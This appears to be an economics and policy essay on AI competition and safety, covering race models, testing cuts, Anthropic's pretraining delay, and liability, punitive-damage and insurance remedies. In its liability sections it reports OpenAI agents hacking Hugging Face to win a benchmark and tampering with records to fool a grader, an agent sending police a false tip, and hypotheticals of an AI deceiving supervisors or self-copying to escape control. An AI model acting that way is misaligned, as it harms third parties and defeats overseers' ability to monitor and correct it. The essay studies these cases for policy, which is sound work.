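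Companies publish a good deal of their safety research, which would be surprising if they feared helping their rivals. Safety and reliability made up 16 percent of the companies' papers in Strauss and colleagues' sample and 12 percent of the universities'. The definition includes work that improves products, which probably raises the companies' share, but the figures are still hard to reconcile with the simple claim that companies leave safety research to others.

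However, free publication doesn't prove that there is enough research. Suppose a project costs 10 and is worth 12 to the firm that does it. The firm goes ahead, and it loses nothing by publishing unless its rival uses the finding to take its customers. If a project with the same cost is worth only 7 to each firm, neither does it, even though it is worth 14 to the two together, and there is no paper to count. Publication does show that companies don't much mind if rivals benefit from the projects they choose to do.

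Developers may themselves gain from safety research. Delaney and colleagues expect a reputation for safety to attract talented staff and customers. A developer whose tests become the official standard also avoids having to adapt to someone else's. Because an accident at one company could damage the whole industry, each company has some reason to make its rivals safer.

These motives would lead companies to make different choices about what to publish. A company that wants to recruit would publish work that impresses other researchers, whether or not the public notices. One that wants to influence standards would release its testing methods in usable form before officials settle on the rules. A company protecting its reputation would publish its successes and hold back embarrassing findings about its own products. Strauss and colleagues suspect companies of holding back such findings, but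 their figures don't clearly show it. Papers on behaviour such as persuasion and flattery made up about 0.4 percent of the output of companies and universities alike. That may still be low for companies, which can see how millions of people use their models, while universities mostly can't.

Openness may also be declining. Strauss and colleagues found signs that institutions published less AI research in 2024 than in 2023, with the steepest fall at Google DeepMind, and they cite a report that the company was holding papers back for competitive reasons. But these findings cover AI research in general, and Google DeepMind's fall may partly reflect its shift from research to products. The blog post *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) used an AI model to sort publications by title and found that safety's share had fallen at Anthropic, risen at OpenAI and risen slightly at Google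 DeepMind. The fall at Anthropic may only mean that its product teams now publish more. To find out whether companies are hiding safety findings from rivals, an investigator would need to compare what their safety teams finish with what they release, and check whether the withheld findings are the ones rivals could use most easily.

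## Testing the claim that competition makes developers cut safety

If developers are in a race, each would test for longer and release more slowly if it could count on its rivals to do the same. We would therefore expect a developer to take less care when a rival catches up, and more care again when the pressure eases.

Many people in the industry believe that competition makes developers cut safety. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that each company is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) claims that companies often cut planned safety tests short when a rival announces a breakthrough, but gives no data. So far, researchers have done more to work out how developers would behave in a race than to measure what they do.

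### How the race models work

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published an early model of this competition in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Each team has some skill at building AI and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Its progress is its skill minus s, the team that gets furthest wins, and the chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's s. More teams, or more hostility between them, can make disaster more likely. Better information can also raise the risk, because a team that sees a close rival knows it has to give up safety to stay ahead.

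Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model a race between firms to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people, in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, if more firms share the same total resources, they put more of those resources into speed.

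To see why, suppose for simplicity that a firm's chance of arriving first equals its share of the industry's total speed, and that one firm then speeds up by 10 percent.

| Equal firms | Chance of winning before | Chance after speeding up | Proportional gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 50% | 52.4% | 4.8% |
| 4 | 25% | 26.8% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 10% | 10.9% | 8.9% |

If only the winner's AI can cause a catastrophe, a firm's neglect of safety matters only when that firm wins. The expected harm from neglect is therefore smaller when the firm is less likely to win, and the firm weighs the extra danger against the proportional gain in the last column. That gain grows with the number of competitors.

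Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a critical market size above which firms keep racing even though success has a negative expected value. In smaller markets, a firm that reaches AGI can expect to be better off. In the invented numbers below, a firm gains 100 by winning safely, and every firm loses 900 if any of them causes a catastrophe.

| Firms | Chance of catastrophe | Expected value if the firm wins | Expected value if a rival wins |
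|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7% | 30 | −63 |
| 3 | 9% | 10 | −81 |
| 4 | 11% | −10 | −99 |
| 5 | 12% | −20 | −108 |

With four firms in the race, even the winner expects to lose 10, and each loser expects to lose 99. Suppose one firm pulling out would cut the chance of catastrophe from 11 to 9 percent. Leaving would reduce that firm's expected loss by 18 (2 percent of the 900 it would lose in a catastrophe), but it would also give up a one-in-four chance of being 89 better off, which is worth about 22, so it stays in. University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* quotes Dziuda's explanation that a catastrophe would hit firms whether or not they took part, so they "may as well participate".

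More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on the risk of catastrophe depends on the same critical market size. Below that size, firms put enough of the extra resources into safety to make AGI less likely to end in catastrophe when it arrives. Above it, extra resources make catastrophe more likely. A tax on computing power could therefore increase the risk of catastrophe in an industry with few firms, although it would still delay AGI.

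All of this requires a large advantage to being first. An article in Lawfare disputes that such an advantage exists, arguing that AI competition has no finish line, that rivals quickly copy what a leader learns, and that AI products show few of the network effects that would let a first mover keep its customers.

### How much of the haste comes from rivalry

A developer that ignores harm to others would hurry even without a prize for coming first. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to separate the two causes by asking how much danger another month's delay must remove before a company accepts it. With three companies, the answer has three parts:

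0.25% for the cost of waiting + 0.50% for danger that falls on the other companies + 7.5% for the contest ≈ 8.3% a month

The percentages measure cumulative hazard, which is close to the probability of catastrophe when that probability is small. Under a common rule that served all three companies' interests, the delay would be worth accepting for a reduction of only 0.25 percent. In Gan's model, racing companies get through the most dangerous period of AI development in 18 months, and the common rule lengthens that period to 69 months.

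Gan assumed that racing companies put half their computing power into making models more capable, then set the contest's strength to produce that result, so the large figure for the contest isn't evidence about real companies. The contest's share also depends on the assumed danger. It accounts for about 65 percent of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule if catastrophe is 75 percent likely at full speed, and 44 percent if catastrophe is 25 percent likely.

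The strength of the contest is still worth measuring because the model's results are sensitive to it. If arriving early mattered half as much, companies in the model would put 8 percent of their computing power into capability research instead of 50 percent. An investigator could estimate the contest's strength from how many customers a developer gains by releasing a better AI model a month before its rivals, and how many it keeps once they catch up.

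### A test for two developers

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, an online essay by a philosophy teacher, uses four quantities to ask when two developers could agree to hold back:

- W is the gain from winning the race safely;
- L is the loss if the rival wins it safely;
- D is the loss from a catastrophe;
- q is the probability that the winner's AI causes a catastrophe.

If both developers hold back, nothing changes and each gets 0. A developer that races alone expects

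(1 − q)W − qD

This is more than 0 only if (1 − q)W is greater than qD, which rearranges to

q < W/(W + D)

If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, D = 9W and the threshold is 10 percent.

If a developer's rival is already racing and the developer races too, it has an even chance of winning, and its expected payoff is (1 − q)(W − L)/2 − qD. If it holds back, its expected payoff is −(1 − q)L − qD. Racing is better by (1 − q)(W + L)/2, which is positive unless catastrophe is certain. The table shows one developer's results when W and L are both 100 and D is 900.

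| What happens | Catastrophe 5% likely | Catastrophe 20% likely |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 |
| The developer races alone | 50 | −100 |
| Both race | −45 | −180 |
| Only the rival races | −140 | −260 |

At 5 percent, the developer does better by racing whatever its rival does, although both would prefer that neither raced. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the choice between careful and fast releases in the report's first example. A promise to hold back needs enforcement, because each side gains by breaking it even if the other keeps it.

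At 20 percent, the developer wants to hold back if its rival does and to race if its rival races. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but will settle for a rabbit if they doubt each other. Neither side would break an agreement it expected the other to keep, so each needs assurance that the other will keep it, for example from inspectors who can see what each company is training.

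How sure a developer must be that its rival will hold back depends on the danger. If the danger is 20 percent, holding back is the better choice when the developer is at least 44 percent sure. If the danger is 12 percent, just above the threshold, it must be at least 81 percent sure. The loss from losing, L, doesn't affect the threshold, but a larger L requires more confidence. If L were 300 instead of 100, a developer facing a 20 percent danger would need to be at least 62 percent sure.

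The formula also helps reconcile two claims that seem to conflict. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that even an enormous catastrophe won't deter racers, because they would all suffer it and so it cancels out of each one's decision. That is true when the rival will race anyway, since qD appears in both results, but not when the rival would hold back, because the catastrophe is prevented if both hold back.

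### What the threshold depends on

The 10 percent figure comes entirely from the assumption that D is nine times W. For a shareholder who could either double a $1.5 trillion investment or lose all of it, W equals D and the threshold is 50 percent. The threshold is much lower for an executive who also counts their own death, or everyone else's. Two developers can also disagree about q. If one thinks catastrophe is 2 percent likely and the other thinks it is 20 percent likely, the first will race even if it knows the second will hold back.

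The formula assumes that only the winner's AI is dangerous. If the loser's AI could also cause a catastrophe, independently and with the same probability, then two racers who each carry a 20 percent risk create a combined risk of 36 percent. Joining the race would give a developer −324, compared with −260 for staying out. With these numbers, holding back is best whatever the rival does once q passes 11 percent, so the range in which developers need assurance is very narrow.

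Developers who think they are safer than their rivals have more reason to race. If a developer puts its own risk at 20 percent and its rival's at 40 percent, it must be 62 percent sure that the rival will hold back before doing so itself, instead of 44 percent. If every developer believes it is the careful one, they will find it harder to agree to hold back than their estimates of the danger suggest.

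The example also assumes that losing is as bad as winning is good. If L is only 20, both developers prefer racing to joint restraint when the danger is below about 4 percent. Competition then isn't forcing them into an outcome they both want to avoid, so the case for a rule has to rest on harm to other people.

Real developers can also watch each other and respond. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can change speed at any time while safety knowledge improves at a steady rate. Disaster becomes possible once the more advanced firm gets ahead of that knowledge. The firms gain from keeping pace with safety knowledge together, instead of racing, when

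yearly hazard from racing ≥ (1 − g) × yearly profit growth from racing

where g is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the firms' top speed. If racing together makes profits grow by 40 percent a year and safety progresses half as fast as the firms could, the hazard has to be at least 20 percent a year. Profit-seeking firms would therefore race through dangers that most people would find intolerable.

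Fudenberg and Koh find that only racing lasts when the hazard is low, and only pacing lasts when it is high. At intermediate levels, either can last, so the firms' expectations of each other matter. Faster safety research and more patient firms favour pacing. Secrecy works against pacing, because a firm that can hide its best model for a while can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

### Measuring testing time and release dates

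The most direct way to check the claim is to see whether developers shorten their safety tests in response to rivals. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving testers days to assess new models, compared with months for GPT-4. This fits the claim, but automated tests may have made the work faster, and a decline over two years doesn't show that OpenAI was responding to any particular rival.

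An investigator could get round this by comparing how long the developer planned to test each model with how long it actually did:

planned weeks − actual weeks = a + b × (rival launched during testing) + c × (increase in capability)

b should be positive if competition cuts testing short, and close to zero if developers would move just as fast without rivals. Automation shouldn't distort the result much, because a developer with faster tests would plan less time for testing. Companies rarely publish their plans, so the investigator would need access to internal schedules.

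Release dates are easier to find but harder to interpret. When OpenAI presented GPT-4o the day before Google's developer conference in May 2024, for example, it may have rushed the model, or it may have held back a finished one until the release would attract the most attention. Competition can also delay releases. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that firms may wait to learn from a rival's experience, so a company that releases later than planned may be free-riding on its rivals rather than taking more care.

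The investigator should also record who is ahead. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of people chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. Those who fell behind took more risks. Companies differ from experimental subjects, but Fudenberg and Koh's pacing firms behave similarly, with the follower racing while the leader pauses. A study that averaged leaders and followers could therefore miss a strong effect on the followers.

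Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein's *Race to the Bottom*, a study of structural biology, is a good model for testing this claim. Structural biologists work out the shapes of proteins and compete to publish first. They deposit their results in a public database that includes objective measures of each result's quality. Hill and Stein predicted each project's importance from facts known before it began. Projects with higher predicted importance attracted more competition, and scientists finished them faster and to a lower standard.

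Important proteins might be harder to study well, so Hill and Stein looked separately at scientists whose jobs depended less on publishing first. The link between a project's promise and the quality of the work was weaker for these scientists, which suggests that competition caused at least part of the effect.

An AI version of the study would need the same ingredients:

- a measure of quality that the developer doesn't control, such as the number of serious flaws that independent testers find in the month after release;
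- a prediction, made before testing begins, of how much a release is worth commercially;
- a comparison group under less pressure, such as publicly funded developers.

The biologists' database covers many thousands of proteins, but frontier developers release perhaps a few dozen important models a year. With so few models, an AI study could detect only large effects.

### Safety policies that depend on rivals

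Some companies state in advance that they may change their conduct in response to a rival's. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

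The race claim predicts this, but the clause could make sense without a race. If criminals can already get the same help from a rival's unprotected model, OpenAI's safeguards prevent less harm, and even a developer that paid for all the harm it caused might relax them. An investigator could test the two explanations by checking which safeguards a company relaxes. A company responding to the change in danger would relax only the safeguards against abilities its rival had already released, while one responding to lost sales would also relax others that slowed it down or annoyed its customers.

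### Anthropic's delay

If AI development were a simple prisoner's dilemma, no company would slow down on its own. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argued for slower progress and promised outside evaluators employee-like access to Anthropic, but said that limits on speed would require coordination between companies.

On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic had nevertheless delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model. The delay is at least six weeks, from November to January, and gives the company time to improve security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling the delay "very substantial", since leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports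 that Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical staff from capabilities work to projects such as alignment.

This counts against the simplest version of the race claim, but how strongly depends on how much the delay set Anthropic back. One reader commented under StanislavKrym's post that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and been about to use its computing power for later stages anyway. Records of how the company used its computers in those weeks would help settle this. The staff transfers are harder to explain by convenient timing.

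Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day it announced the delay, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). If investors had expected the delay to lose the company its lead, the price should have fallen. But this is only one day's trading, and the figure isn't adjusted for the rest of the market. The stock was also newly listed and had dipped below its offer price the week before, as Parekh (2026) notes in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*.

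Competition may even have encouraged the delay. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a "Race to the Top" in which companies copy each other's safety practices to attract staff and customers. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and reports that those companies then take more interest in it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, suspects that some candidates name a practice to fit in, which would give other companies a false idea of what matters to recruits. Either way, this competition should improve the precautions that outsiders can see, and a race to the bottom should appear first in hidden precautions, such as the thoroughness of internal tests.

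The delay may do little to slow AI as a whole. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 6 percent of the six weeks. One company's restraint has more effect in Gan's model, where one of three companies slowing to the pace of the common rule achieves 27 percent of the risk reduction that the rule would bring if it bound all three. The two estimates don't conflict, because Gan's example involves far greater restraint than Anthropic's.

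Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it to improve the capabilities of later ones. This wait looks smaller than the pretraining delay but may matter more, because it applies to every new model instead of happening once. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days.

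Rivals' responses will be better evidence than the announcement itself. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect competitors to slow down when one firm credibly commits to moving more cautiously. In Gan's model, competitors may slow down or speed up, depending on how large the prize is compared with what each company keeps if it loses. If OpenAI and Google lengthen their schedules in early 2027, that will be evidence for a stag hunt, whereas bringing releases forward to take advantage of the gap would look more like a prisoner's dilemma. The best baseline would be their plans from before November 30, because a company may delay for reasons unrelated to the announcement.

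### Agreed limits

On the day Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that the suggested metric is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of about 8, and a lower score means better prediction.

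A shared measure could provide the assurance that a stag hunt requires, but it would not be enough in a prisoner's dilemma, where each company would gain by breaking the limit even if all the others respected it. A company could also stay within the limit and pull ahead through later training, because perplexity mostly reflects pretraining. And if companies measured only the models they release, they could still race to improve the ones they don't.

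The companies have already agreed to something weaker, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed on September 29, 2026. It commits them to internal controls and outside audits, but it is voluntary, has no penalties and doesn't limit speed. Gan concludes that it would not slow the race, because each company still gains as much as before from going faster. Audits might lead companies to do more safety research, but in the model companies that do more of it also race harder, which cancels some of the benefit. When every company raises safety's share of computing power from 5 to 25 percent, the chance of catastrophe falls only from 75 to 54 percent.

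### Why companies ask for rules

A company in a race should want a rule that binds everyone, just as Schelling's hockey players wanted a rule on helmets. Bueno de Mesquita told the University of Chicago that firms may support regulation because common limits relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety. That would explain why companies warn about AI while spending billions on it. Amodei adds that, for legal reasons, companies cannot easily coordinate on some limits without government support.

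Critics suspect that large companies want rules that burden smaller rivals. Fudenberg and Koh cite warnings that government intervention could mainly protect established firms and their profits. If a compulsory audit cost $20 million a year, Anthropic would take in that much in under three hours at its revenue rate for the third quarter of 2026, while a start-up with $40 million in annual revenue would spend half its revenue on the audit. A leading company may also like a rule that keeps every company in its current position, and Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for a slowdown.

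These explanations predict support for different rules. A company that wants relief should ask for limits on speed that bind both itself and its closest rivals, and should not object to exempting small firms that are far behind. A company that wants to burden small rivals should prefer fixed costs that apply to everyone and resist limits on its own fastest work.

Amodei proposes risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, which impose costs that large companies can carry more easily. He also proposes a speed limit on using AI to improve AI, which would fall hardest on the leaders, including Anthropic. He wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic will wait 14 days on its own. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14 days hopelessly inadequate. But if competition makes developers cut safety,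 we would expect a company to do less on its own than it would accept for everyone. The same gap would appear if Anthropic wanted credit for supporting a strict law that it didn't expect to pass.

In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei also opposes any weakening of companies' liability for harm and wants states to remain free to go further than federal law in most areas. His support for liability is hard to explain as an attack on small rivals, because victims gain most by suing companies that can pay. His support for state laws is more ambiguous, since a large company can comply with fifty sets of rules more easily than a small one.

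A company that wants rules to lock in its lead should support them when it is ahead and lose interest when it falls behind. Amodei argued for AI regulation in Senate testimony in 2023, when Anthropic was far smaller than Google or OpenAI. That favours the explanation that Anthropic wants relief from competitive pressure, though a company can start with one motive and later acquire another. The same comparison for OpenAI, Google and Meta would show whether their support has changed with their position in the race.

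Even a rule that a company supports for selfish reasons could reduce the danger. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, fewer competitors mean a safer race, so a rule whose costs drive some of them out would lower the risk while giving the survivors more market power. But the model concerns firms that could plausibly reach AGI first. Driving out a start-up that only builds products on other companies' AI models would reduce competition without slowing the race.

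## Checking whether liability and insurance would be enough

If a market-failure story about AI passes its checks, the next step is to choose a remedy. A good rule is to start with the mildest remedy that would work if the story were true, then check whether the conditions that remedy depends on hold. A mild remedy does less damage if the story turns out to be wrong. If one of its conditions fails, fixing that condition may still be less burdensome than moving to a stricter remedy. For example, requiring developers to keep records of what their AI agents do imposes a much smaller burden than banning agents, and the records may be all that victims need to find out whom to sue.

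For harm to outsiders, liability is the natural remedy to try first, because developers can build and release what they like as long as they pay for the damage. It works only if:

- someone can trace the harm to a particular developer;
- the developer can pay;
- a victim, or someone acting for the victims, is alive and able to sue;
- a court can judge whether the developer took enough care, or the law makes that judgement unnecessary.

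Chisholm, in *Before Regulating AI, Try the Laws We Already Have*, argues for something close to this rule. Chisholm says lawmakers who want to regulate before anyone is hurt should name the danger, show why current law falls short and fit the remedy to the gap. Otherwise, they should wait for experience to reveal the gaps. Waiting suits harms that start small, but experience comes too late if the first case bankrupts the developer or kills the people who would have sued.

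### The law in late 2026

Americans harmed by AI mostly rely on general law. Under the usual standard, negligence, victims must prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care. The law professor Gabriel Weil explains in *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk* that this is hard because a victim has to identify a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the harm, and simply not building or releasing the model doesn't count.

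The law is even less clear when AI agents break into computers. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a debate over whether to use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, consumer protection rules or a new federal law. The Act targets intentional intrusion, so it fits poorly when nobody told the agent to attack. Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI is an open legal question, according to *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026).

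Claims will become easier in the European Union from December 9, 2026, when software, including AI, will count as a product and victims of a defective AI system will no longer have to show that its maker was careless. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) adds that makers can be liable for faulty updates and missing security updates while they control the software. Austria was still preparing its version of the law five days before the deadline. The new rules also leave a large gap, because a company that sells an agent under its own brand will owe compensation for injuries to people but not for money the agent loses (ActuIA, *Agents IA*, 2026).

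The European Commission proposed separate AI liability rules in 2022 and withdrew them in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialists and Greens in the European Parliament want new rules, while the centre-right thinks the EU's AI Act is enough.

### What the first cases show

In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Lopez (2026) says in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work* that the agents were trying to beat a benchmark that often set impossible tasks. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the company was testing the agents with reduced safeguards and had not told them to target Hugging Face.

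The case meets most of the conditions for liability. Hugging Face still exists, OpenAI can pay for damage on this scale, and OpenAI accepts that the agents were its own. But tracing the agents to OpenAI took time. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI didn't realise it was responsible until nearly a week later, after Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

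In another case, described in *Strict liability is gaining traction* (Kahn, 2026), an Anthropic agent tried to fill in US visa applications and sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. Anthropic apparently found out months later, when it went back through its logs. Victims of AI agents may therefore depend on the developer keeping records and being willing to check them. Lopez raises a harder case, in which an agent with its own money copies itself to a rented server and leaves no owner to sue. Nobody has yet documented such an agent.

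Two lawsuits followed the Hugging Face hack, neither brought by Hugging Face. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued in September. Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that the group wants a court order to keep OpenAI's agents out of other people's systems and is not asking for damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". In October, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced a bill to make companies liable when their agents hack other people's systems. California filed the second suit in November.

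The damage was small, since the agents reportedly took little more than the answers to a benchmark. Compensation for that loss would be a negligible expense for OpenAI, although a similar failure might have shut down a hospital.

Most of the other prominent cases concern users. A mother alleges that ChatGPT's design led to her daughter's suicide, according to CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a claim that the chatbot designed a schedule for a woman to come off the medicine keeping her alive. The legal group Tech Justice Law filed three more suits against OpenAI in October 2026, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old. These are allegations, but the cases should show whether courts can judge how carefully a developer built its chatbot. Tracing the conversation is relatively easy because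 the developer has a record of it, but proving that the conversation caused a death is harder.

Even people who win in court may recover little if the developer is bankrupt. Kahn notes that the chatbot company Character.ai filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, though the filing doesn't show that lawsuits ruined the company.

### Removing the need to judge care

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. Courts already apply this rule to unusually dangerous activities, such as keeping a tiger or using dynamite, and Porcaro wants them to treat advanced AI the same way. Victims would still have to prove who caused the harm, but judges would no longer have to decide how much testing was reasonable.

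Strict liability also gives developers a reason to look for new precautions. A court that applies negligence will usually ask only whether a developer followed established safety practices. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, points out that a developer that must pay for harm even when it followed those practices gains from inventing better ones. This matters in AI because nobody yet knows how to make very capable systems reliably safe.

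Kahn warns that strict liability might not work and could discourage companies from publishing open models. It might also push AI companies into their customers' businesses, presumably because a developer that pays for its customers' mistakes would prefer to control how they use the model.

### Weil's damages for near misses

Strict liability doesn't help if a disaster is too large for anyone to pay for. Weil therefore wants courts to charge developers for catastrophic risk when a smaller accident reveals it, by adding punitive damages to the victims' compensation.

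Weil's example is an AI system that runs a trial of a risky drug. Unable to recruit enough volunteers honestly, it deceives and coerces people into joining, and hides this from its supervisors. The drug harms 100 of them, at $100,000 each. Suppose the court finds that releasing such a system also carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion:

compensation = 100 × $100,000 = $10 million

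punitive damages = 0.2% × $1 trillion = $2 billion

Each victim would receive $20 million on top of the $100,000. A developer that expected to pay such sums would have a reason to reduce the risk of a catastrophe.

But a $2 billion award reflects the full risk only if every such release leads to a near miss and a successful lawsuit. If only one in ten does, developers expect to pay an average of $200 million per release for a risk worth $2 billion. The award would have to be $20 billion for the expected payment to match the risk, and a smaller developer couldn't pay that.

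US law is also an obstacle, because courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness and dislike awards that are many times the compensation. In the example, the ratio is 200 to 1. Weil thinks that state courts could change these rules but that legislation would be more effective, because developers would then know about their liability before the first case.

Someone would also have to estimate the 0.2 percent. A jury that chose 0.02 percent would award $200 million instead. Weil replies that regulators need a similar estimate to decide how strict a rule should be, and that they have to make it before the system has failed in a revealing way. That is a fair point, but a jury that has just heard about a failure may overestimate how likely a worse one was.

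Weil's most serious concession is that the proposal works poorly if developers expect few near misses. Developers might also learn to prevent the small accidents that lead to lawsuits without making a catastrophe less likely. Weil would therefore have courts award punitive damages only to the extent that the best precautions against the small accident would also have reduced the larger risk. Courts would need technical evidence to determine this.

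### Hanson's formula

The economist Robin Hanson proposed a cruder version in *Foom Liability*. "Foom" is a nickname for a scenario in which an AI system improves itself very quickly, escapes its owners' control and kills everyone. Hanson is less worried about this than many people are, and wanted a policy that would help a lot if the risk is high and cost little if it is low. For every such disaster, Hanson expects many near misses in which the system fails to hide its plans or seize control. An AI owner would be strictly liable for certain harms and would pay

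D = (M + H) × F^N

where H is the harm to the victims, M is a fixed sum above zero, and F is a multiplier greater than 1. N is how many of eight warning signs contributed to the harm:

- the system was improving itself;
- it acted as an agent;
- it could do a wide range of tasks;
- it deceived people intentionally;
- its owner monitored it negligently;
- its values had changed greatly;
- it fought its owner for control of itself;
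- it stole other people's property.

Suppose lawmakers set M at $10 million and F at 3, and an accident does $10 million of harm. With none of the signs, the owner pays $20 million. With four signs, it pays $1.62 billion, and with all eight, about $131 billion. Hanson would require owners to carry insurance so that they could pay.

With this formula, the court doesn't have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe. But each sign triples the bill in this example, so both sides would fight hard over questions like whether a system's values had "changed greatly". In the Hugging Face case, for instance, the agents tried to tamper with their own records to fool an automated grader. A lawyer could call that intentional deception, and OpenAI's lawyers could reply that a model seeking a high score didn't intend to deceive anyone.

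### Why testing and approval can beat a bill for damages

In the economic model by Guerreiro and colleagues, liability can fail even if courts trace every harm and measure it correctly. Suppose releasing an AI model would be worth $100 million to its users, the developer would collect all of that value as revenue, and the release would have a 10 percent chance of doing $5 billion of damage to others. The expected damage is $500 million, so society is better off without the release.

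| What the developer has to pay | What it expects to pay | Its choice |
|---|---|---|
| All the damage | $500 million | Doesn't release |
| Damage up to its revenue of $100 million | $10 million | Releases |
| All the damage, but it thinks the risk is 1 percent | $50 million | Releases |
| A charge in advance, equal to the expected damage | $500 million | Doesn't release |

In the second row, limited liability leads the developer to treat a $5 billion disaster like a $100 million one. The third row shows that even a developer with unlimited money will go ahead if it is too optimistic. Compulsory insurance might help with both problems, but making developers hold more money would help only with the first.

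The advance charge gets the release decision right even under limited liability, because it takes all of the developer's revenue. In the model, it fails at an earlier stage, when the developer chooses how many people to test the product on. A larger test is more likely to reveal harm but also exposes more people to it. With one possible setting of the model, the chance of learning anything from a test is

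√(number of testers ÷ 10,000)

up to a maximum of 100 percent. A test on 100 people then has a 10 percent chance of revealing the risk, and a test on 2,500 people has a 50 percent chance. If each tester adds $1,000 of expected harm and the information is worth $10 million, the best size is 2,500. A developer that expects good news, and so values the information at $20 million, would choose 10,000 even if it paid the $1,000 for every tester.

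A higher charge per tester could bring that developer back to 2,500 testers, but the right charge depends on how optimistic the developer is, which the regulator can't see. A limit of 2,500 works for every developer that would otherwise test on more. After the test, the regulator uses the results to decide whether to allow a full release or order the product's withdrawal. If the risk is small before testing, the regulator allows release without a test. In the model, this policy gives the best possible result even when liability is limited.

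The model assumes that the regulator's view of the risk is the right one, and that withdrawing a product ends the harm. But a developer can't withdraw open weights, and a test of a very dangerous system could itself cause the disaster. The model also includes only one developer, so nobody loses a race while waiting for approval. In an earlier version by Guerreiro and colleagues, the developer also chooses how ambitious to make its AI. Testing and approval then don't guarantee the best result, because the developer may choose the wrong level of ambition.

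Guerreiro and colleagues also note that a tax that confiscated the revenue of any developer that departed from the efficient plan could work as well as prior approval. Their argument therefore supports firm limits over gradual charges, but doesn't show that prior approval is the only way to set those limits.

### When insurance reduces harm

Insurance can cover damages that a developer couldn't pay alone, but it also creates moral hazard by weakening the developer's reason to take care. Which effect is stronger depends largely on whether the premium changes with the developer's behaviour.

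In the earlier example, an accident would cause $10 billion in harm, and its probability is $1 million divided by spending on care. The developer could pay only $2.5 billion itself.

| Insurance | Care the developer chooses | Chance of an accident |
|---|---|---|
| None | $50 million | 2% |
| Full cover, with a premium equal to the expected loss at the developer's actual level of care | $100 million | 1% |
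| Cover for everything above $100 million, with a fixed premium | $10 million | 10% |

In the second row, each improvement in safety lowers the premium by as much as it lowers the expected harm, so the developer takes the right amount of care. In the third row, the developer pays the same premium however careless it is and loses only the first $100 million, so the insurance makes an accident five times as likely.

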